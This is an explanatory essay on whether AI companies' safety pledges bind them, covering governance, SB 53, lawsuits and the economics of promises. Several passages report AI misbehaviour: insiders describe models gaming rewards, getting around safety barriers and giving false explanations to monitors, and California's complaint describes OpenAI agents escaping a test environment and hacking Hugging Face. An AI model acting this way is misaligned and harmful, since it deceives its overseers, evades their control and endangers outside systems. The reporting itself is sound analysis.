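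It is more informative about the leaders. Senior scientists at competing companies endorsed by name the idea that somebody should be able to slow all the companies down, and they would find it awkward to say later that the tools for doing so are unnecessary.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had also signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

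Coxon's post could not bind Anthropic. It is more credible because he gave up his job, which a researcher who thought the company was behaving well would have had little reason to do. He had also seen both companies from the inside, so he could speak reliably about how colleagues talked and worked, but less reliably about what either board would do after a bad test result. He was also campaigning, since he urged other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions".

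People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, and some of them explain very little. In February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* described an Anthropic researcher who was leaving partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves". Coxon's account is more useful to outsiders because his colleagues could confirm or dispute it.

Two of them confirmed parts of it. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity. A disclaimer like this removes any apparent authority to speak for the company, but it does not make the testimony less credible.

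Hubinger's percentage added little new information. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from losing control of advanced AI. His remark that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence is more useful because it describes the company's own work. Aligning superintelligence means getting AI systems that are far more capable than humans to do what humans intend. The three men's agreement should count for less than three independent reports would, since they worked at the same company and may have formed their views in the same conversations.

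Anthropic's official message was different. Not long before, the company had announced steps to put safety ahead of speed wherever the two conflicted, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon could not overrule that statement, but repeating it would not have proved him wrong.

### Anonymous employees and official replies

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their unreleased models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says the report drew on more than two dozen sources. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Insiders also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

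The sources had two technical worries. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for passing tests, and they said more capable systems get better at cheating for the reward, even by getting around safety barriers. They also said the most advanced models show less of their reasoning and sometimes give false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

Two dozen people at companies with thousands of employees are too few to show how common a view is, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter. Their descriptions of faults in the models are better evidence than their number, because outside testers with access could look for those faults. If the descriptions are right, the tests a safety officer relies on may be misleading.

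Both companies answered through spokespeople, who did have authority to speak. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe, and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when ...", as quoted in International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. "Might" and "could" describe options that the companies already had. The companies were more definite about their conduct. Anthropic mentioned delays in the early training of a recent model, and OpenAI had said on 18 November that it was holding back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra. At the time of the report, neither had announced that it would stop releasing models.

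### Structures meant to outlast an executive

Both companies have arrangements that are supposed to keep safety from depending on whoever is in charge.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation status | Stockholders with a minimum holding | The board together with a stockholder majority |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, the company and some long-standing stockholders | The trustees and company, or a large enough stockholder majority without the trustees |
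| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The committee and the board of OpenAI's nonprofit | That board, within the limits of the 2025 undertakings |
| OpenAI's undertakings of October 2025 | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | OpenAI, with the attorneys general's agreement |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is one, and its public benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A 2021 version referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" (quoted in Willison, 2026), so even a charter purpose can change.

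This status lets directors sacrifice profit for safety but seldom forces them to. People whom an unsafe model might harm cannot sue over how directors balance the two. In an unlisted company, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported a $1.5 trillion valuation for Anthropic's share sale, at which 2% would be $30 billion. For listed companies, Delaware requires only $2 million of stock. Anthropic's listing therefore gave many more people the right to sue, but they would rarely win, because the courts accept any informed and disinterested decision that a sensible person could approve.

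The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, who elect and remove certain directors through a special class of stock. Anthropic announced that these directors became a majority of the board in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined. But the trustees do not fully control that majority. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, they choose three of the seven directors directly, and other stockholders elect another three. The trustees nominate the seventh, but they need the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control to appoint or remove that person. If the two groups of three disagreed over a release, the seventh director would decide.

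The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade or replace directors. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters through a single share, and any four of them decide how to cast that vote.

In a post on whether the Trust was powerless, AI Lab Watch objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. Anthropic calls the provisions that allow this a failsafe, and there is a case for one, since five unelected trustees could also act badly. Since the filing, thezvi has concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, but that it will run the company once enough founders have left. The Trust may therefore constrain Amodei's successors more than it constrains him.

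OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require additional safeguards and halt a model's release, so it has more direct power over releases than Anthropic's trustees have.

To restructure in October 2025, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. It agreed to keep the committee in the nonprofit and to have the company's directors consider only its mission, not stockholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. Of the four arrangements, these commitments come closest to a duty to perform, because public officials outside the company can insist on them. But those officials must be willing to act, and the parties can renegotiate. One observer told Fortune (2026)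 that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement should its structure get in the way of a share sale.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit might have established whether OpenAI's founding promises were enforceable. Musk gave $38 million to the nonprofit he co-founded in 2015. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning it towards profit. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, both men removed and the restructuring undone. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that Musk had given the money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026).

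On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026), so it never chose between these accounts. He had filed in 2024, and the law allowed three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

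Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still described this as a vow. The Ninth Circuit appeal it reported as under way was brought by his company xAI in a separate trade secrets case.

The two sides disagreed about when any breach had happened. Musk argued that it was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until a Microsoft investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove its caps on profit. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. When a company departs from its mission in stages, a donor may not have enough evidence of a breach until it is too late to sue. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI kept its founding promises or whether they were binding.

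### Five statements about one model

Suppose a company called Northmere has built a model called M4. Its rules require the head of safety to sign off before any release. In one week, five people make statements about M4. The table gives each statement two separate rankings, with 1 the highest, for how firmly it restrains the company and how much it reveals about whether M4 is safe.

| Speaker | Statement | Restrains Northmere | Reveals M4's safety |
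|---|---|---|---|
| Board chair | "The board has voted to wait for an outside laboratory's report." | 1 | 3 |
| Head of safety | "M4 failed our biological weapons test twice, and I haven't signed." | 2 | 1 |
| Chief executive | "We'll release it in March if it's safe." | 3 | 4 |
| Lobbyist | "We support a law requiring outside tests." | 4 | 5 |
| Researcher who has just resigned | "They'll release it in March whatever the tests show." | 5 | 2 |

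The chair's statement ranks first for restraint because she is reporting a decision of the whole board, which the officers must obey until the board changes it. The chief executive's ranks below that of the head of safety, although he is her superior, because he decides what counts as safe and so has promised very little. To release M4 without her signature, he would first have to change the rule requiring it, which others would notice. The lobbyist may speak for Northmere but is describing a law that does not exist.

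The head of safety's statement is good evidence about M4 itself, because she has seen the results and her claims are specific enough to check. The researcher gives no results, but his resignation suggests he saw something that worried him. His resignation would be weaker evidence if he had worked on another model. The board's vote is also weaker evidence, since a careful board might want an outside report even on a safe model.

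The first four statements are compatible. Northmere could fix M4, get a good report and release it in March with the head of safety's signature. The researcher is predicting what the company would do if the report were bad, and nobody can test that prediction unless the report is bad.

Now suppose Northmere's sales director has signed a contract to supply M4 to a bank by 31 March, with no exception for failed safety tests. An observer should then think a March release more likely, because the bank can claim damages if Northmere delivers late, while nobody outside the company can sue if the board reverses its decision to wait.

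## When the law holds a company to its safety statements

Unlike the bank, most people who heard Northmere's statements about M4 have no contract with the company, so they need some other legal ground. American law offers two. The first is a duty to perform, which is a legal obligation to do what was promised that a court or regulator can enforce. The second is liability for deception, which is legal responsibility for misleading people with a statement and does not necessarily require the speaker to do what the statement said.

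Suppose Northmere announces on its website in January that an outside laboratory will test every model before release, then releases M4 untested in June. If Northmere has a legal duty to do what it announced, only the missing test matters, and a court could penalise the company for it or perhaps order the test. Under the law of deception, a court would ask what readers took the announcement to mean in January and whether that was false. If Northmere had already cancelled the laboratory's contract by then, the announcement was misleading from the start. If the company meant what it wrote, changed its mind in May and told everyone so, it probably deceived nobody. If it left the announcement online after changing its mind, it began to mislead people in May.

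A promise can be a lie even though it concerns the future, because it implies that the speaker intends to keep it. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, an English case of 1885, company directors borrowed money from the public, saying they would spend it on improving buildings and expanding the business, when they wanted it to pay off pressing debts. The court held them liable, and Lord Justice Bowen remarked that the state of a man's mind "is as much a fact as the state of his digestion". American courts recognise the same wrong as promissory fraud, but they do not accept a broken promise alone as proof that the speaker never meant to keep it. A plaintiff usually also needs documents or witnesses from the time it was made.

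### Why a public pledge is seldom a contract

A company that posts a pledge on its website usually gets nothing in return, so the pledge, like Altman's answer to the senators, is not a contract. A contract also needs terms definite enough for a court to apply, which many pledges lack, and an apparent intention to be legally bound. A lawyer could argue that companies signing a joint pledge gave their promises in exchange for one another's, but sponsors generally call these pledges voluntary, as the White House did with the commitments it collected in 2023, and a court would take that word as a sign that nobody meant to create a contract.

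Promissory estoppel is an exception. Under this doctrine, a court can enforce a promise made for nothing in return if the speaker should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. A hospital that turned down a competing product because Northmere had promised independent tests might have a claim. A citizen who merely felt reassured would not, because she did nothing differently, and the same is true of most people whom a dangerous model might harm.

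A customer with enough bargaining power can avoid the problem by writing the safety promise into its purchase contract. The company then has a duty to keep the promise, but it owes that duty only to that customer, and the two can agree to drop it.

### How SB 53 makes a company's own text binding

A company has a duty to the rest of the public to keep its safety commitments only if a statute imposes one. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, as the first law in the country to regulate frontier developers. Its central provisions, in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, apply mainly to large frontier developers. SB 53 defines these elsewhere as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates,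 took in over $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds for deciding that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside testers, and the security of unreleased models. The company must also explain how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.

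SB 53 sets no threshold of its own and leaves that choice to the company. Northmere could write that it will withhold any model that gives useful help with a biological weapon in one test out of ten, or only a model that does so in nine out of ten. Either rule appears to be lawful, but Northmere must follow whichever one it publishes. Since the start of 2026, a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law in California, as well as risking its reputation.

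The company can still change its framework, which it must review at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and California sets no standard for the justification. The section also does not specify which version binds the company before publication. A developer that loosened a threshold on 1 March and released a model on 2 March could apparently wait until 31 March to give its reasons. However, it must publish a report on each new model no later than the release, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under the framework.

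SB 53 also creates liability for deception. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The statute limits the term "catastrophic risk" to risks such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

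Both bans exempt a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances, so honesty alone is not enough. The exception covers only statements. A company that honestly misreads its own framework may therefore have a defence for claiming to comply with it, but this exception gives it no defence for failing to comply.

The statute also sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which only the attorney general can sue for. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the smallest of the large developers could pay the maximum for one violation with less than a day's revenue, though several violations would cost more. A fine of this size is unlikely to decide whether a company delays a valuable model, and the publicity of a lawsuit might matter more.

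### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI faced a public accusation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that February. Altman had said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires special safeguards meant to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

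OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with the model, the company said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate on its own for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report was meant to clarify it.

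| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the safeguards apply | High cyber risk | High cyber risk together with long-range autonomy |
| What OpenAI had concluded about the model | It had high cyber risk | It had high cyber risk but not long-range autonomy |
| Did the safeguards apply? | Yes | No |

The second condition is also hard to test. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project argued that these could not prove the model lacked such autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. On OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards applied depended largely on the company's own judgement.

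If the attorney general sued, a court would first have to decide what the framework meant. Judges in contract cases often resolve ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it, which here would favour the Midas Project. SB 53 does not specify whether the same approach applies to a framework, and a judge might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a rule it had reasonably understood differently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, denied that the wording was ambiguous and said OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

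The good-faith exception could help OpenAI with a different charge, that it made a misleading statement about its compliance. Its spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If OpenAI had in fact broken its framework, that statement might count as misleading, but the company could answer that it had believed a reasonable reading of an unclear text. OpenAI also had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days if the explanation in its safety report changed the framework, but not if it only clarified it.

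No official has publicly settled these questions. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No finding or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex was public when the state sued OpenAI over another matter in November. The Midas Project can complain but cannot sue under SB 53, and its complaint does not show that OpenAI broke the law.

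In September the group alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This second allegation is easier for outsiders to check than one about a model's autonomy, because they can see whether the documents were published. But SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments that the company's framework calls for, so a court would again have to start from what OpenAI had written.

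### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued under older laws in San Francisco Superior Court over an attack that July on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. Experimental OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had reached the internet from a closed test environment and broken into the platform. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together.

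The first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To show that a practice was fraudulent, the state has to prove that it was likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. But according to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and by its own account learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies.

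The exact wording of the assurances will matter, and the complaint's introduction mostly paraphrases them. A general claim to have appropriate safeguards is hard to prove false. But if OpenAI told people it watched every test constantly, a two-day attack it failed to notice would be strong evidence that the statement was false.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI itself told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number still bears on the deception claim, because a company that knew of repeated escapes while it was describing its controls as strict would find that description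 harder to defend. The dates of the incidents and of the assurances are therefore important.

The second claim is public nuisance, which does not depend on anything OpenAI promised, so a developer that had published nothing about safety could face the same claim. Under California law, a public nuisance is a harmful condition that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and public officials can ask a court to end it. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this harm outweighs any social value the testing has.

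The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not SB 53. A direct SB 53 claim is also unlikely because the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law. But the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its Unfair Competition Law claim, because a business practice is "unlawful" under that law if it violates some other law. The state's allegation about internal policies would fit that argument if the policies were part of OpenAI's published framework.

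A plausible reason for the choice is that the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements about ordinary security too. SB 53's bans on misleading statements concern catastrophic risk and compliance with a framework, and the Hugging Face attack seems to have fallen far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

Its penalties can also exceed those of SB 53, because courts may count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

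Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and he wants a judge to order changes in how the company works. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the orders would force OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI would then be legally required to do roughly what the state says it had already assured the public it was doing.

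OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. If other laboratories have the same problem, that may help OpenAI argue that its testing was no worse than normal practice, but any false statement about its own controls would still be false. In the remarks news outlets quoted, Pusateri did not address whether the earlier assurances had been accurate.

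The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state claims to have received little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively and would continue to. When the state filed, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

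OpenAI has since made new statements that could matter in a later case. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites the company's response to the attack, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls on agents, building more isolated test environments and investing significantly more in stopping misaligned behaviour. If it is not doing these things, those statements may also be deceptive.

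### Federal deception law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring similar cases nationwide. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

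Facebook's case shows how a published promise can become an enforceable duty. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. One of the charges closely resembles a broken promise about safety tests. Facebook had claimed to certify the security of apps in its "Verified Apps" programme, but according to the FTC it did not.

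Facebook settled without admitting the allegations. The order, which became final in 2012, barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and have outsiders assess it every two years for 20 years. Before the order, its privacy promises had been company policy, which it could change. Breaching the order could lead to civil penalties, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had done so.

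The FTC generally cannot fine a company the first time it deceives consumers under Section 5, so the penalty came eight years after the first accusation. Frontier AI changes much faster than that. An order can still hold a company to terms the commission negotiated, while SB 53 lets the company write its own.

Materiality may be the hardest element to prove for promises about catastrophic risk. Someone who pays for help with spreadsheets might have bought the same subscription without any pledge about biological weapons. Materiality is easier to prove for claims that a product is safe for its own users. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it delivered dangerous content to minors, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. Such a claim could clearly influence parents. Business customers might also care whether a developer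 keeps its agents contained, because an escaped agent could attack their systems.

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An investigation lets the commission demand documents that outsiders cannot get, including internal messages that may show what a company knew when it made a promise. Opening one is not a finding or a formal accusation that anyone deceived consumers.

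### What investors can sue over

Investors have stronger rights than consumers when a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact (one important to a reasonable investor) or was misleading because it left one out. The buyers do not have to prove that the company knew of the error. If they paid $100 a share and the shares are worth $70 when they sue, they can claim up to $30 a share, minus any part of the drop that the company shows had other causes.

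For statements elsewhere, such as in an essay or interview, investors normally sue under Rule 10b-5, which prohibits securities fraud. They must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was, that the investors relied on it (which courts often presume when shares trade on an efficient market), and that it caused their loss.

Under either law, courts disregard puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. "We take safety very seriously" is probably puffery, while "an outside laboratory tested M4 before release" is a statement of fact. Two lawsuits from outside the AI industry show how much this distinction matters.

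In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. The company had told investors that safety was its first priority and had published accident rates that compared well with the industry's. Investors alleged that the rates were false and that Massey had a record of serious safety violations. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, and the case later settled for $265 million. No jury decided whether Massey had committed fraud, but the ruling showed that investors could sue over safety statements that a company had backed with figures.

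Investors sued Yum! Brands, which owns KFC, because it had praised its strict food safety standards even though tests had found drug residues in chicken from its Chinese suppliers. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their suit in 2015. A company can have strict standards and sometimes fail to meet them, so the failed tests did not make the praise false. An AI developer that boasts of rigorous testing without describing any results would have a similar defence.

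The law partly protects statements of opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about what it knew or how it formed its view. Suppose Northmere writes, "We believe our safeguards are adequate," and its directors leave out two failed tests that its head of safety had reported. Investors could argue that the sentence implied the company had a stronger basis for its belief than it did.

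Promises about future conduct may fall under a statutory safe harbour that has covered listed companies' forward-looking statements, including plans and forecasts, since 1995. A company is generally safe from private suits over such a statement if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering. The usual explanation is that a company going public has no record of public reporting against which investors could check its forecasts, and has a strong motive to make them attractive.

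A plan to test every model therefore gets less protection in a first prospectus, such as Anthropic's, than in the same company's later reports, but it still isn't a guarantee. Before 1995, courts had developed a rule that specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading, and they can still apply it to a first offering. Northmere would risk liability mainly if it had already dropped the plan, or if it warned that tests "may" fail when they already had.

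Securities law protects people who buy shares but does not require a company to be safe. If Northmere truthfully told investors that it would release models despite failed tests, they would have no claim when it did. But they might sue if it promised rapid releases while secretly planning to hold its models back.

### Whether liability teaches companies to promise less

Companies can reduce all these risks by promising less. A framework that commits a company to little is hard to breach, and courts tolerate puffery, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little, since a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and not violate it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI was accused of breaking a broad rule and defended a narrower version of it. Its next framework could adopt the narrower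 wording.

How much a legal penalty adds to a safety pledge's credibility depends on its size and on which developers are likely to incur it. Suppose a developer gains 2 when the public believes a precise pledge. A sincere developer has a 5% chance of breaking it, by mistake or under unforeseen pressure, and an insincere one has an 80% chance. If each breach carries a penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 0.5 for the sincere developer and 8 for the insincere one, so only the sincere developer makes the pledge. With a penalty of 1, both make it. With a penalty of 50, neither does, because even the sincere developer expects to lose 2.5. Any penalty between 2.5 and 40 separates the two, as education does in Spence's example.

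These figures are invented, but they show that the objection and the case for liability can both be right, at different penalty levels. Good-faith exceptions help because they spare mainly sincere companies. SB 53's maximum of $1 million looks more like the penalty of 1 than the penalty of 50, at least for a company with billions in revenue. Fear of the fine alone therefore doesn't explain a vague framework well, although lawyers may also worry about private lawsuits and bad publicity.

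SB 53 limits a company's retreat from its safety promises in two ways. A large developer must publish a framework that addresses all ten subjects, whereas it could choose not to make a voluntary pledge. If it materially weakens a rule, it must publish the new text and explain why. Neither requirement prevents a company from writing a weak framework, but customers and legislators can see when it has weakened its promises and ask what changed.

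Liability might also discourage companies from warning people. Four days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofit groups brought their own case under the Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups accept the companies' own descriptions of catastrophic risk as true and rely heavily on them to argue that the companies know their systems are dangerous. An executive who reads the complaint may decide to say less about the dangers.

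A company selling shares has a reason to keep warning of serious risks, because leaving one out can make its prospectus misleading. One passage the groups quote comes from Anthropic's amended registration statement of 10 November 2026, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning gave Anthropic's opponents evidence, but omitting it could have exposed the company to claims from its investors.

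## Conditional and revisable commitments

Deception law mostly applies to speakers who never meant to keep a promise or who hid a change of mind. But a company can sincerely pledge to pause, later announce openly that it has changed its mind, and never pause. Economists have a standard explanation for such reversals that doesn't assume dishonesty.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) calls a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when it is made but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. In one of the paper's examples, a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain announces that it will build no dams there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and nobody would need the dams. But once houses stand on the plain, protecting them is better than letting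 them flood. Builders foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

### A promise to pause, in numbers

Suppose Northmere announces that it will pause training if its next model turns out to be dangerous. The announcement earns it goodwill worth 3 from recruits, customers and regulators. If the danger appears, Northmere will lose 5 by pausing or *r* in reputation by breaking its promise. It will already have benefited from the goodwill by then, so its decision depends only on whether *r* is greater than 5.

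| | Total if *r* is 2 | Total if *r* is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Announce, then pause | 3 − 5 = −2 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Announce, then break the promise | 3 − 2 = +1 | 3 − 6 = −3 |

The promise holds only if *r* is at least 5. Listeners who expect *r* to be 2 therefore discount it from the day of the announcement, and Northmere doesn't get its 3, however sincere its chief executive is.

A high *r*, however, can make promising worse than saying nothing. If *r* is 6 and Northmere is certain that the danger will appear, promising leaves it 2 worse off. A binding promise leaves the company better off only if the chance of having to pause is below 60%, because the expected cost of pausing is then less than 3. So a company may promise sincerely while the danger seems remote and want to be released as it gets closer. The example leaves out any benefit from pausing. A company that expected the pause to prevent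 a disaster would count that benefit too, and might keep its word even if *r* were low.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to make rules slow to change. They suggested that Congress could legislate economic policy rules that took effect only after two years, which would leave little room for acting on short-term temptations. An AI developer could similarly promise six months' notice before loosening its safety framework.

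### Four kinds of exit clause

An exit clause affects *r*, because a company that uses one can say it followed its published rules. Suppose Northmere would lose 6 in reputation by openly breaking its promise but only 2 by using a clause. Adding the clause could then lead Northmere to abandon a promise it would otherwise have kept. Without a clause, though, a careful company might refuse to promise anything.

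The clauses differ in what releases the company from its commitment. The examples below come from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of its revised Preparedness Framework, and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Kind of exit | What releases the company | Example |
|---|---|---|
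| Amendment at will | It rewrites the text | Anthropic: "We will continually update the RSP as we learn more" |
| Author's judgement | It decides that the trigger has not occurred | Anthropic: a model is highly capable "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold" |
| Matching by competitors | A rival does not take similar precautions | OpenAI: "we may adjust our requirements". Google DeepMind: adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
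| Lapse | The circumstances that created the duty end | Anthropic: it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |

The power to amend matters most, since a company can use it to remove any other duty in the document. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic commits to publishing the new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. SB 53 requires the company to publish a justification for material changes to its framework, but does not let outsiders veto them.

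Outsiders find it harder to notice a company's judgement that its model falls just short of a threshold than a change to its policy, because only the policy change requires the company to show new text. OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy was such a judgement, at least on the company's own reading of its framework.

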